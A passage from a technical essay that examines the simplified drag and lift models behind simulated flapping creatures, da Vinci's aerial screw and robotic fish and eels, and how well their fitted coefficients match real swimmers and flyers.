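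Suppose the two wings have a combined area of 0.02 square metres, a drag coefficient of 1.5 and a stroke of 0.2 metres, in air with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. At 2 metres a second, the downstroke produces 0.072 newtons of upward drag for 0.1 seconds. At 1 metre a second, the upstroke produces 0.018 newtons of downward drag for 0.2 seconds. The net upward impulse is 0.0036 newton-seconds over a beat of 0.3 seconds, which gives an average lift of 0.012 newtons, enough to support 1.2 grams. Under the linear law, the average lift is zero at any pair of speeds.

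Slowing the upstroke further soon stops helping, because the creature spends more of each beat without upward force. For a downstroke at speed v and an upstroke at speed u, the average lift is

½ρCA × uv(v − u)/(v + u)

For a given downstroke speed v, the average lift is largest when the upstroke speed u is 0.41v, and even then it is only 17 percent of the drag on the downstroke.

Carrying a realistic weight this way takes a lot of power. To hold up 20 grams, about the weight of a small songbird, the same wings would have to move down at 8 metres a second and up at 4, beating about 13 times a second. They would deliver about 4 watts to the air, or 200 watts per kilogram of body. Chin and Lentink (2019), in *Birds repurpose the role of drag and lift to take off and land*, measured an average of 211 watts per kilogram of breast muscle in parrotlets, a kind of small parrot. At that output, the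 drag flyer would have to be almost entirely muscle. If its wings turned edge-on for the upstroke and moved at the same speed both ways, it would need only about 0.9 watts.

Furukawa and colleagues derived the condition for flight from energy rather than impulse. They integrated the lift over the angle of each stroke, subtracted the upstroke's total from the downstroke's, and set the result equal to the energy needed to raise the creature by a height h. The units do not match, because force times angle is in newtons and weight times height is in joules. The left-hand side is missing a factor of the distance from the joint to the point where the force acts. Some of their lift formulas also divide by the square of the wing's moment of inertia, where the first power follows from the preceding step.

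Correcting these slips would not make the argument valid, because the work a wing does against drag goes into the air and not into raising the body. The same reasoning would predict a climb under the linear law, since a fast downstroke does more work than a slow upstroke, but the average lift under that law is zero. The argument also uses weight only as a divisor, so any difference between the two speeds gives a positive height, whatever the creature weighs. A faster downstroke is necessary for this kind of flight but not sufficient. By the impulse calculation, a creature heavier than 1.2 grams sinks at the speeds in the example.

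### Evolving the balance

In Furukawa and colleagues' simulation, the creature lost its balance even when both wings beat at the same speed, because small numerical errors accumulated in the physics engine. A gust of wind would have a similar effect, so the creature needed a way to correct its balance.

Each wing joint had a small neural network. Its two inputs described how the body and the wing were tilted relative to the vertical, and its two outputs set the speeds of the right and left downstrokes. A genetic algorithm adjusted the networks over 200 generations with a population of only ten, so it ran at most about 2,000 tests. Each creature's score was its height summed over the test. In the best creature, one wing beat faster when the other beat slower, as correcting a roll would require.

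The team then joined copies of the unit into bodies with 8, 12 and 24 wings, which also flew using the evolved controllers. Per-face drag omits the wake between neighbouring wings, so twelve units produce twelve times the lift of one and weigh twelve times as much. The larger body can therefore lift itself if a single unit can, which makes the result better evidence for the balance controller than for the 24-winged body. In the follow-up *"Behavior Composed" for Artificial Flying Creature* (Furukawa, Morinaga and colleagues, 2011), a creature learned flapping and gliding separately and then learned when to switch between them.

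Wings that twist do not need an uneven beat. *Research on the Behavior of Flying Creatures in Virtual Environment* (Ooe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2010) used almost the same drag law, with a coefficient of 1.1, but let each wing flap through 90 degrees either way and twist through 45. The creature had a wingspan of 2.4 metres because the physics engine's joints tended to become unstable in smaller bodies. It started 20 metres up and had 20 seconds to fly toward a target, and the test stopped if its head sank below 10 metres.

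With a population of 40, scores stayed low for about 800 generations and then rose sharply. The best creature stayed airborne but only circled to the left, its body rotating as it flapped. Ooe and colleagues blamed the rotation on the lack of a limit on the force that moved the wings. The neural network's outputs hardly changed during the flight, so each wing followed a nearly steady sine wave. Because the beat was even, the lift probably came from the twist, so this stroke probably depends less on the drag law than Furukawa's.

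Some real animals use drag to support their weight. Chin and Lentink flew five parrotlets between perches 80 centimetres apart, in a chamber whose floor, ceiling and two walls measured the forces on the air. At takeoff, the birds swung their wings along a steep path, so drag on the downstroke pointed mostly upward and supported nearly half their weight. In *A computational study of the aerodynamic forces and power requirements of dragonfly Aeschna juncea hovering*, Sun and Lan solved the Navier–Stokes equations for a hovering dragonfly and found that drag supplied about 65 percent of the vertical force. Furukawa and colleagues therefore had good reason to think drag could support weight. But both animals also rely on lift, and the parrotlets' upstroke takes almost no aerodynamic power.

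### What a plate in steady air can show

Furukawa and colleagues concluded that their method needs a smaller coefficient than the textbook one, because in their plate test a coefficient of 1.15 matched solver results for 2.0.

That conclusion depends on which pressures they compared. A textbook coefficient includes the push on the front of a plate and the suction behind it, while their law acts only on the front. If they averaged the solver's pressure over the front alone, a coefficient of 1.15 would leave out the suction, and 2.0 would be closer to the total force. Setting a drag coefficient in a solver is also odd, because a solver normally calculates drag from the flow.

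The plate was also held still in a steady stream, where the wake has time to settle. If each wing in the earlier example is 10 centimetres wide, it travels only two widths before it reverses and moves back through the air it has just disturbed. Reversing also takes force because the wings carry air with them, up to 1.9 grams for the pair by Jung's thin-plate formula. Turning that air from 1 metre a second upward to 2 metres a second downward takes an impulse of up to 0.0057 newton-seconds, about 80 percent of the impulse from drag on the whole downstroke. This impulse cancels over a full beat, but the joints still have to supply it.

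Steady coefficients can overestimate or underestimate the forces. Chin and Lentink note that steady-flow models underpredict the drag on a flapping wing at steep angles, so a coefficient lowered to suit a still plate could be too low for a beating wing. A better test would move the same plate up and down in the solver at the creature's speeds and compare the average lift and peak torque.

### Leonardo da Vinci's aerial screw

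Yamamoto and colleagues tested their drag law in air by simulating Leonardo da Vinci's aerial screw. The screw rose slightly and unsteadily. Since the machine is usually thought unable to fly, they attributed the rise to the fact that their simulation did not model airflow.

Da Vinci's aerial screw can produce useful lift. The usual view denies this and also makes a separate claim, that a person could not turn the screw hard enough. In *Aerodynamics and Aeroacoustics of da Vinci's Aerial Screw*, Prakhar, Seo and Mittal (2025) solved the Navier–Stokes equations for a modernized screw with a single turn, and it produced lift at all three speeds they tried. The University of Maryland's *The Da Vinci Drone* describes Crimson Spin, a small aircraft that engineering students flew on four spiral blades of this type.

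It is less clear whether the screw is efficient. Prakhar and colleagues compared it with a two-bladed rotor of the same radius that produced about the same lift. The rotor needed 1.73 times as much power per unit of lift, because the screw's large sail let it turn more slowly. But they calculated power from pressure alone, and friction on such a large sail would narrow the gap. Their highest Reynolds number for the screw was 8,000, whereas a small drone typically operates at about 200,000. Prete (2022), in *Revolutionary Flight Vehicle Based on Leonardo da Vinci Aerial Screw*, reports that such screws produce significant thrust but use more power.

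The second claim holds up much better. The least power that an ideal rotor needs to hover is

P = T^1.5/√(2ρA)

Here T is the weight the rotor must support and A is the area of the circle it sweeps. For a 70-kilogram person under a weightless rotor 4 metres across, the power comes to about 3,300 watts, roughly ten times what a fit cyclist can sustain. Prakhar and colleagues also call human power impractical.

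Yamamoto and colleagues' model carried no person. Its shaft weighed 1.2 kilograms, and an ideal rotor of the screw's diameter would need about 25 watts to hold up that weight. The sail adds weight and a real screw is far from ideal, but the constant torque of 15 newton-metres did not limit the power, which would reach 470 watts at five turns a second. A light screw with a motor could well rise in real air, so the simulated rise does not contradict what is known about da Vinci's machine. It does not confirm the drag law either, because nobody built the same screw to measure how fast it climbs.

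The team then designed a simpler helicopter with two rotors that turn in opposite directions and a weight hanging below. An optimizer trained a neural network to hold the helicopter at 20 metres. After 1,000 rounds of training, it climbed quickly to that height and stopped with almost no overshoot. Yamamoto and colleagues took the natural-looking flight as support for the drag model. But the network received height and climbing speed as inputs and could adjust the torque to correct for too much or too little thrust, so the helicopter might have hovered just as well with a badly wrong drag coefficient.

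### Wings with lift and stall

Shim and Kim evolved the shape of the wings as well as the flapping motion. Each wing is a skeleton of thin cylinders with weightless triangular films stretched between them, like a bat's wing. The genes set the lengths, angles and joints of the cylinders and the position of the wing on the body. The motion of each joint follows a smooth repeating curve through up to four control points, and all the joints repeat their motion at the same rate.

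The program divides each film into patches and gives every patch both lift and drag:

L = ½ρ C_L S v²

D = ½ρ C_D S v²

S is the area of the patch and v is the speed of the air across it, without the part that flows along the wing toward the tip. At small angles, the coefficients come from standard wing theory:

C_L = 2πα × AR/(AR + 2)

C_D = 0.1 + C_L²/(π AR)

Here α is the angle of attack in radians, measured from the angle at which the wing produces no lift. AR is the aspect ratio, the wingspan squared divided by the wing area, so a long, narrow wing has a high value. Air leaks around the tips of any real wing, which reduces lift and adds drag, and the formulas make both effects smaller for long, narrow wings.

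At an angle of 10 degrees, a wing with an aspect ratio of 8 has a lift coefficient of 0.88 and a drag coefficient of 0.13. Under the quadratic law with a coefficient of 1.5, a flat surface at the same angle has a lift coefficient of about 0.045. The wing formulas give about 20 times as much lift at this angle, so a creature can support itself by moving its wings forward through the air instead of beating them straight down.

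Lift stops growing with the angle of attack when the flow separates from the top of the wing and the wing stalls. In Shim and Kim's curve, lift rises to a peak and then drops, while drag continues to rise until its coefficient reaches 2 near 90 degrees. Without a stall in the model, a creature could evolve to fly with its wings at unrealistically steep angles.

In the model, the peak lift coefficient is proportional to the wing's aspect ratio and equals 1.6 at an aspect ratio of 7.25. If this rule holds over the whole range, the narrowest evolved wing, with an aspect ratio of 17.8, could reach a lift coefficient of 3.9. That is implausibly high for a simple wing in steady flow, and an optimizer could exploit it. Three of the four small creatures did evolve very narrow wings, but narrow wings also have less drag under these formulas, so the high peak may not be the reason.

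Steady-flow formulas suit these creatures much better than they would a hovering one. The published masses, wing areas and speeds give an average lift coefficient in flight of between 0.33 and 0.66, well below the stall. The creatures also travel at least 15 times the average width of their wings during each beat, so they leave most of their wake behind. Furukawa's flyer, by contrast, repeatedly beats its wings through the same air.

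### Resemblance to birds, evolved and imposed

A flying animal needs a lot of power to hold itself up at low speed and a lot to overcome drag at high speed. A graph of power against speed is therefore U-shaped, and the bottom of the curve is the speed at which flight takes the least power. Shim and Kim estimated this minimum-power speed for each creature with a formula from research on birds:

V = 3.02 × (m²/(b²S_b))^¼

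Here m is the creature's mass in kilograms, b is half its wingspan in metres and S_b is the frontal area of its body in square metres. A creature four times as heavy, with the same wingspan and frontal area, should fly twice as fast.

The score rewards time in the air, steady height, a steady body, low joint torques, and forward speed up to the minimum-power speed. Speed beyond that earns nothing extra, because the program sets no firm limit on muscle strength and creatures could otherwise evolve to fly extraordinarily fast. Each creature starts its test at its own minimum-power speed, and the 12 that Shim and Kim describe flew at between 0.82 and 1.22 times that speed. This shows that they could keep flying at the speed they were given, not that evolution discovered how fast birds fly.

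Shim and Kim required at least one joint in every creature to oscillate, because rewarding time in the air favoured gliders that held their wings still and sank slowly. They also limited size, wing loading (mass divided by wing area) and beat frequency, and did separate runs for three weight classes.

| | Small | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass allowed, kg | 0.02–0.7 | 0.1–10 | 10–50 |
| Mass evolved, kg | 0.028–0.049 | 2.2–2.8 | 15.3–18.3 |
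| Wing loading allowed, g/cm² | 0.1–0.5 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Wing loading evolved, g/cm² | 0.10–0.20 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Beats per second allowed | 1–20 | 1–8 | 0.5–4 |
| Beats per second evolved | 2.3–7.1 | 1.1–2.1 | 0.8–1.3 |

Shim and Kim took the limits on wing loading from real flying animals, and the evolved values are close to the lower limits, especially in the heavy class. Selection evidently favored larger wings until the limit stopped it, so the realistic wing loading is a result of the limits. The films weigh nothing and can't tear, so the only drawback of a larger wing is some extra drag.

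Larger creatures beat their wings more slowly, as larger birds do, even though the allowed frequency ranges overlapped enough for a small creature to beat its wings as slowly as a heavy one. The small creatures still beat their wings more slowly than Shim and Kim expected. Wing shape hardly differed between the classes.

### Disturbances and Strouhal numbers

Shim and Kim also tested whether the four medium creatures could recover from a sudden push, an ability the score did not directly reward. First they applied a nose-up or nose-down torque of 10 newton-metres to the body for ten time steps, a tenth of a second. All four recovered in a series of shrinking swings, although one somersaulted first.

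A sideways roll was harder to recover from. Shim and Kim applied 100 newton-metres for a single step, which gives the same total twist. One creature recovered in a wide, flat spiral and lost little height, while another spiralled downward. A third, which was among the steadiest in the nose-up and nose-down tests, rolled over and crashed. Each of its wingbeats took 0.9 seconds, and Shim and Kim thought it had tipped too far before its next downstroke.

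The creatures have no sensors for balance, so any recovery comes from their body shape and regular wingbeat. When the wings sit above the centre of mass, the body hangs below them like a pendulum and tends to swing back to level. Shim and Kim considered this placement necessary for recovering from a roll. The genes could apparently place the wings level with the centre of mass or above it, but never below, which would have made stable designs easier to find. The recoveries are still better evidence than the flight speeds, because one creature failed the recovery test, which shows that success was not guaranteed.

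Shim and Kim then compared the wingbeats with those of real animals using the Strouhal number:

St = fA/U

Here f is the number of beats per second, A is the vertical distance the wingtip travels in a stroke, and U is the forward speed. A low value means the wing beats slowly or in short strokes relative to the forward speed. Fish, dolphins, birds and bats tend to cruise at values between 0.2 and 0.4, where a flapping surface usually produces thrust most efficiently.

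The 12 evolved creatures had Strouhal numbers from 0.095 to 0.241. Only two, both heavy, reached 0.2, the bottom of the efficient range. Shim and Kim describe the values as similar to those of real animals and note that birds have lower values than bats, but the similarity is looser than this suggests because the other ten creatures fall below the efficient range. The program did not set the Strouhal number directly, and its limits allowed much higher values. But the speed target kept the speed U within a narrow range, and the penalties for torque and for bobbing up and down favoured small, slow beats.

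The model also leaves out vortex shedding, which helps explain the efficient range. As Shim and Kim explain, a wing works best when it sheds a fully formed vortex at the end of the downstroke. If it beats too gently, the vortex leaves too early, and if it beats too hard, the wing runs into the vortex on the way back up. Their creatures shed no vortices, so they gained nothing from this timing. In a full fluid solver, some of them might fly more efficiently with a stronger beat.

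Shim and Kim list other missing effects, including how one wing segment affects another and how the force varies along the wing. These probably matter less in steady cruising than in takeoff, hovering or a sharp turn, where the wings meet the air at steeper angles and the wake stays close to the body.

### Feathered birds for animation

Wu and Popović attempted takeoffs, turns and landings. They designed an eagle, a raven and a sparrow by hand, with jointed skeletons and feathers that bend and twist, and calculated lift and drag on each feather segment. The animator draws a flight path, and the program uses simulated annealing to find each wingbeat. It starts with a guess, makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them. It runs 1,000 trials per wingbeat and selects for wingbeats that follow the path smoothly without excessive effort on the upstroke. A 3.8-second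 flight by the sparrow took more than five hours to compute.

They found that flight looked natural without turbulence, but that flexible feathers were important. On the upstroke, the main feathers twist and let air through the gaps between them, which reduces the downward push. Later animators relied more on examples. In *Data-driven Control of Flapping Flight*, Ju, Won and colleagues had a simulated dove track wingbeats recorded from a live one. In *How to Train Your Dragon*, Won, Park and colleagues trained an imaginary dragon to fly from examples.

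The coefficients are the weak point of Wu and Popović's model. Measurements for bird wings cover only a limited range of angles, so they filled in the rest with invented curves, and they admit that their choice of values was not far from trial and error. They gave the sparrow a peak lift coefficient of 3.0, compared with 1.6 for the raven and 1.8 for the eagle. Chin and Lentink later measured values of about 3 in parrotlets, so the sparrow's figure is possible. But the parrotlets reached it in the middle of a downstroke, helped by a vortex attached to the front edge of the wing, while the sparrow's formula gives the same coefficient whenever the feather meets the air at that angle. A bird's takeoff is not evidence that a coefficient is right if an animator raised the coefficient until the bird could take off.

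## Matching a simplified fluid model to a real swimmer

Wu and Popović had to guess many of their wing coefficients. Roboticists can instead film a machine as it swims and adjust the coefficients until a simulated copy moves the same way. They can also run the machine with motions they didn't use in the fit and check whether the copy predicts the machine's speed. Successful predictions are the best argument for models that store no fluid motion, because they show that the forces can still be accurate enough for a given job.

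### A robotic fish made of ellipsoids

Michelis and colleagues used a robotic fish 57 centimetres long, 25 tall and 17 wide. Its front is rigid, and its tail is a fabric-covered frame on four thin rods of nitinol, a springy metal alloy. A single motor bends the tail into an S by pulling on two fishing lines that act as tendons. Foam keeps the fish at the surface.

The simulated copy runs in MuJoCo. It replaces the flexible tail with rigid segments joined by springy hinges, and the program treats each part as an ellipsoid when it calculates the fluid forces. The drag on an ellipsoid moving at velocity v is

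F = −ρ[c_b A + c_s(A_max − A)]|v|v

Here A is the area the ellipsoid presents to the flow, and A_max is the largest area it could present. The blunt coefficient c_b sets the drag on a part moving broadside. The slender coefficient c_s sets most of the drag on a thin part moving edge-on, where per-face drag is almost zero. A third coefficient, for angular drag, sets the torque that resists turning.

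The model also includes Kutta lift, which acts on a part tilted relative to its direction of motion, such as a wing, and Magnus lift, which acts on a part that spins as it moves, such as a thrown ball. The program calculates added mass from the ellipsoid's dimensions, and according to MuJoCo's documentation the user can't scale it. That leaves five coefficients to fit, three for drag and two for lift.

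### Three steps to a fit

Michelis and colleagues measured the tail before they fitted the fluid model. The order matters because a fit can compensate for one error by introducing another. Maloney and colleagues point out, for example, that if the simulated tail is too floppy, the fit can make up for it with too much angular drag.

To match the tail's stiffness, the team removed the tendons, bent the tail and let go. It swung mainly at 3.5 cycles a second. They then adjusted a single stiffness value, shared by all the simulated hinges, until the simulated tail swung at the same main frequency.

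Next they held the robot fish's head still in air and ran the motor at 0.60 and 1.19 turns a second. They adjusted the length of the simulated crank, which pulls the tendons, so that the simulation matched the positions of 11 markers on the robot as closely as possible. The average errors were 26.0 and 26.5 millimetres, which they attributed mainly to drifting markers and imperfect construction. The best crank length was 39.5 millimetres, close to the 40 millimetres they measured on the robot.

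They then put the fish in a pool, recorded one swim at each of the same two frequencies, and searched for the five coefficients that best reproduced both swims. The average marker errors were 28.8 millimetres at the lower frequency and 16.1 at the higher one. These are no worse overall than the errors in air, so the fluid model probably added little error on these two swims.

### Frequencies left out of the fit

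The team then recorded eight more swims at other frequencies. Without further fitting, the simulation predicted the fish's speed with an average error of 0.019 metres a second, or about 3 percent of a body length per second. The errors were larger at higher frequencies. The motor often turned more slowly than commanded, so the team gave the simulation the motor speed measured in each video. The result therefore tests the fluid model given the real tail beat, and a prediction from the motor command alone would have been worse.

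They also predicted the fish's cruising speed with Lighthill's elongated-body theory. Fitted to the same two swims, the theory had an average error of 0.134 metres a second on the other eight swims, seven times the copy's error.

Much of that gap may come from the measurements. The theory depends on the slope of the tail's tip, which the team estimated from the last two markers, and they suspected that this estimate had shifted between the two sets of swims. When they refitted the theory to the eight test swims, its error fell to 0.027. Even with this advantage, the theory was still less accurate than the ellipsoid model, but by only 8 millimetres a second. The ellipsoid model also had five adjustable coefficients, while the theory had two, one of which the team kept between 0.9 and 1.1.

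All ten swims used the same body, moving straight ahead at a steady speed. Michelis and colleagues left turning and acceleration for later work.

### Steering the fish

The simulation ran at 14.58 times real time, fast enough for reinforcement learning. The team trained a controller to steer the simulated fish to random targets in a square 4 metres across. The fish came within 5 centimetres of the target in 93 of 100 trials. In some of the failed trials the target required too tight a turn, and in others the fish narrowly missed and swam on without turning back.

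Maloney and colleagues state that the controller ran only in simulation. It relied on the angles of the tail joints, which the robot can't measure, and it could beat the tail up to 5 times a second, more than four times the higher frequency used in the fit. The 93 percent success rate therefore applies only to the simulated fish, and nobody knows how often the controller would succeed in a pool.

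Maloney and colleagues trained a new controller for a redesigned fish, using only what its sensors and an overhead camera could measure. They fitted separate coefficients for the head and body, the tail and the fin, 15 in all. With one shared set, the angular drag needed to stop the head from swinging too much would also have locked the fin. In an outdoor pool, the real fish came within 5 centimetres of 16 of the 30 fixed targets, and within 20 centimetres of 20. In eight of the trials, the team disturbed the fish, for example by stirring the water or prodding it with a stick.

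Success in the pool is only limited evidence that the simulated forces were right, because the controller continually tracked the target and could correct the swimmer's course. The same controller still worked with a motor that behaved very differently from the one in training. A stroke that runs without feedback, like those of Shim and Kim's flyers, would not allow such corrections.

### A robotic eel in simulated water

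In 2026, Lee, Hu and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics*. Their program solves the Navier–Stokes equations together with the equations for the robot's joints. The simulation is two-dimensional, with cells 1 centimetre across. The eel-like robot has six stiff segments, each 9.8 centimetres long, with thin fins that hang into the water.

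They first made the eel undulate once a second in a pool 122 centimetres square, with its joints swinging 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees either way, and ran 20 trials at each amplitude. They compared the path of the real eel's head with predictions from the grid solver and from Genesis, a robotics simulator that represents water as particles. The grid solver was more accurate at all four amplitudes. At 40 degrees, its forward error was nearly 75 percent smaller than that of Genesis, where the simulated eel hardly moved forward.

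The team then optimized a C-start, the manoeuvre in which a startled fish curls into a C and darts away. The search used gradients from the solver, rather than random changes, to adjust the bend of each of the five joints and the timing and length of the wave that followed. The real robotic eel performed the motion without feedback and made the intended 90-degree turn, but it travelled farther than predicted. Lee and colleagues suggest several causes, including surface waves, which the solver leaves out, and some give in the motors.

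| | Fitted fish | Eel in a fluid solver |
|---|---|---|
| Swims needed to fit the fluid | Two | None |
| Computing time per second of motion | 0.07 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Test on the real robot | Speed at eight new frequencies | Path at four amplitudes, one optimized turn |
| Accuracy | Average error of 0.019 metres a second | Turn correct, distance too short |

The two projects measured different things on different robots, so the accuracy figures don't show which model is better. The eel passed a harder test, an optimized turn that started from rest. The difference in computing time is much clearer, although the two teams used different computers. A Sims run of 24,000 ten-second tests would take about eight months in the eel's two-dimensional solver without parallel computing.

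Genesis, using a particle fluid, took 300 seconds on a graphics processor to simulate the three-second turn, longer than the grid solver took on an ordinary processor. The eel in Genesis also failed to turn.

### What the coefficients absorb

*Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) describes the fish's five coefficients as combining the effects of the water that the model no longer simulates, so they are not measurements of drag and lift in the usual sense. If a vortex behind the fin adds thrust, the fit has to account for that thrust through one of its existing terms. Maloney and colleagues found that their fit inflated the fin's angular drag and lift for this reason, and a separate fit to other data inflated them just as much.

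The fitted values differ enormously from each other and from MuJoCo's defaults:

| Coefficient | MuJoCo's default | Michelis, whole fish | Maloney, head and body | Maloney, tail | Maloney, fin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt drag | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.171 |
| Slender drag | 0.25 | 7.79 | 0.045 | 0.551 | 0.004 |
| Angular drag | 1.5 | 2.81 | 0.81 | 5.43 | 18.3 |
| Kutta lift | 1.0 | 3.84 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 10.1 |
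| Magnus lift | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 1.58 | 5.95 |

In the fit by Michelis and colleagues, the slender coefficient is 19 times the blunt one. Their drag formula would therefore give a very thin plate about 19 times as much drag moving edge-on as broadside, the reverse of what happens in water. This caused no visible error in the tests, because the body's design was fixed and the five terms together gave the right speed. But if an evolutionary search could add a paddle to the simulated fish, drag would determine the best stroke, because Kutta lift is zero when a plate moves exactly broadside or edge-on. The search would select a paddle that pushes edge-on and returns broadside, which would drive a real fish backward.

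A fitted model is more accurate near the data it was fitted to but can be much worse far from them, so it is not always the safer choice for evolving bodies. An unfitted coefficient, such as the 1.5 that Corucci and colleagues used, at least gives a flat plate more resistance when it moves broadside than when it moves edge-on.

A fit can also match one measurement but not another. At first, Maloney and colleagues' simulated fish swam backward for a few strokes before moving forward, which the real one never did. They fixed this by giving errors at the start of each run four times the weight of errors at the end. Some early combinations of coefficients and body mass made the fish swim backward overall, until the team took the masses from the design files instead of fitting them.

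### A search that survived its test

Searching with a fitted model can work. Van Stratum, Gallentine and colleagues (2026) evolved part of a soft robotic lamprey's body along with its stroke, then built the best design, in *Model-based Optimization of Anguilliform Swimming Gaits for Soft Robotic Applications*. The robot swims and climbs. The fluid model combines Lighthill's added-mass forces with the quadratic law for drag normal to the body, and does not model the wake.

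They clamped the robot's head to a force sensor and measured its thrust at frequencies from 0.4 to 7.0 beats a second. No single pair of coefficients fitted the whole range, so they used a drag coefficient of 4.0 and no added mass below 2 beats a second, and a drag coefficient of 3.0 and the full added mass from Lighthill's theory above 3. Between 2 and 3, they changed both values gradually.

A genetic algorithm then varied the length and stiffness of the tail, the air pressure in the front and rear muscles, their relative timing and the beat frequency. After 3,360 simulated swims, it produced a design with a predicted speed of 23.2 centimetres a second. The first version the researchers built was somewhat slower. Earlier tests had shown that the model slightly underestimated the best tail length, so they lengthened the tail to 70 millimetres and measured 21.7 centimetres a second, 6 percent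 below the prediction.

The search probably succeeded because it stayed close to the measurements. The winning design beat its tail 6.3 times a second, within the range the team had tested, and most of the body never changed. The tail's stiffness calls for caution, though, because the search ended at the stiffest tail allowed. When a search stops at a limit, the model may be predicting further gains in a region where nobody has checked it.

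### Noticing when a search leaves the data

A search over bodies can leave the range over which the fluid model was fitted in many ways at once, such as by lengthening a fin, beating it faster or placing it close behind another. Changing one parameter may be enough to leave that range. In *System Identification of Robotic Fish Swimming Reveals Roles of Reactive and Resistive Fluid Force*, Li, Deng and colleagues changed only the motor frequency of their robotic fish and found two distinct gaits. Coefficients fitted to one gait may be wrong for the other.

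The builder should therefore record the motions used in the fit and compare every winner with them. Maloney and colleagues did this by breaking down the tail's velocity by frequency. In their fitting runs, 92 percent of the velocity's power was below 4 cycles per second, compared with 44 percent for the controller that learned to flutter. Velocity works better than angle for this check because a small, fast flutter hardly changes the tail's angle. For an evolving creature, the builder should also compare each part's proportions, angle to the flow and distance from other parts.

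Limiting the search is more reliable than checking afterwards. Maloney and colleagues let their controller choose the strength, offset and frequency of a smooth rhythm, with a ceiling of 4 beats a second in training, and 97 percent of the velocity power then stayed in the fitted range. Smoothing the motor commands instead kept 93 percent in range while the simulated fish swam forward, but only 68 percent when the gait reversed. On the real fish, the team set the ceiling to 6 by mistake, and the tail beat faster than they intended.

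They also varied the fluid coefficients by up to 20 percent during training. This makes a controller less sensitive to small errors in those coefficients, but it can't prepare the controller for a wake, because none of the simulations include one.

Limiting the search to bodies similar to that of a robot already in the pool has a serious drawback. Evolution can refine that robot but can't find a creature as different from it as Sims's watersnakes are from paddlers. To explore further, the builder needs new data during the search.

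In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux collected such data with a four-legged walking robot. Gaits evolved only in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator but 411 on the robot. The team then tested one candidate on the robot every 20 generations, choosing the one that differed most from the rest. The program used these tests to learn to predict where the simulator would be wrong, and the search favoured gaits that scored well and were likely to transfer. With about ten tests on the robot, it found gaits that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and on the robot. It missed the best gaits the robot could perform, which is a reasonable trade-off for finding gaits that also work on the robot. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) mentions a similar approach for a flapping robot,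 whose motion is especially hard to model.

The walking robot's gait had only two adjustable numbers, so ten tests were very informative. Evolving bodies would take more tests, each requiring a new machine, but a fluid solver can replace most of those tests. At the speed of the eel's solver, simulating ten creatures for ten seconds each would take about two and a half hours. Starting each creature near its expected speed can shorten the runs. In *Modeling and Computational Fluid Dynamics Validation of a Nonholonomically Constrained Two-Rigid-Body Swimming System* (2025), one simulated swimmer started at a speed taken from another run, about 0.35 in the study's units, and settled at about 0.38.

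If the solver and the fitted model give different results for a creature, the builder can add the solver's result to the data, refit the coefficients and resume the search. The builder should keep some runs out of every fit, because they are the only independent test. If no set of coefficients fits both the old swimmers and the new one, the model needs another term, or the new stroke depends on moving water. The solver also needs a test against at least one real swimmer, since the particle fluid in Genesis would have led the builder to reject a turn that worked in the pool.
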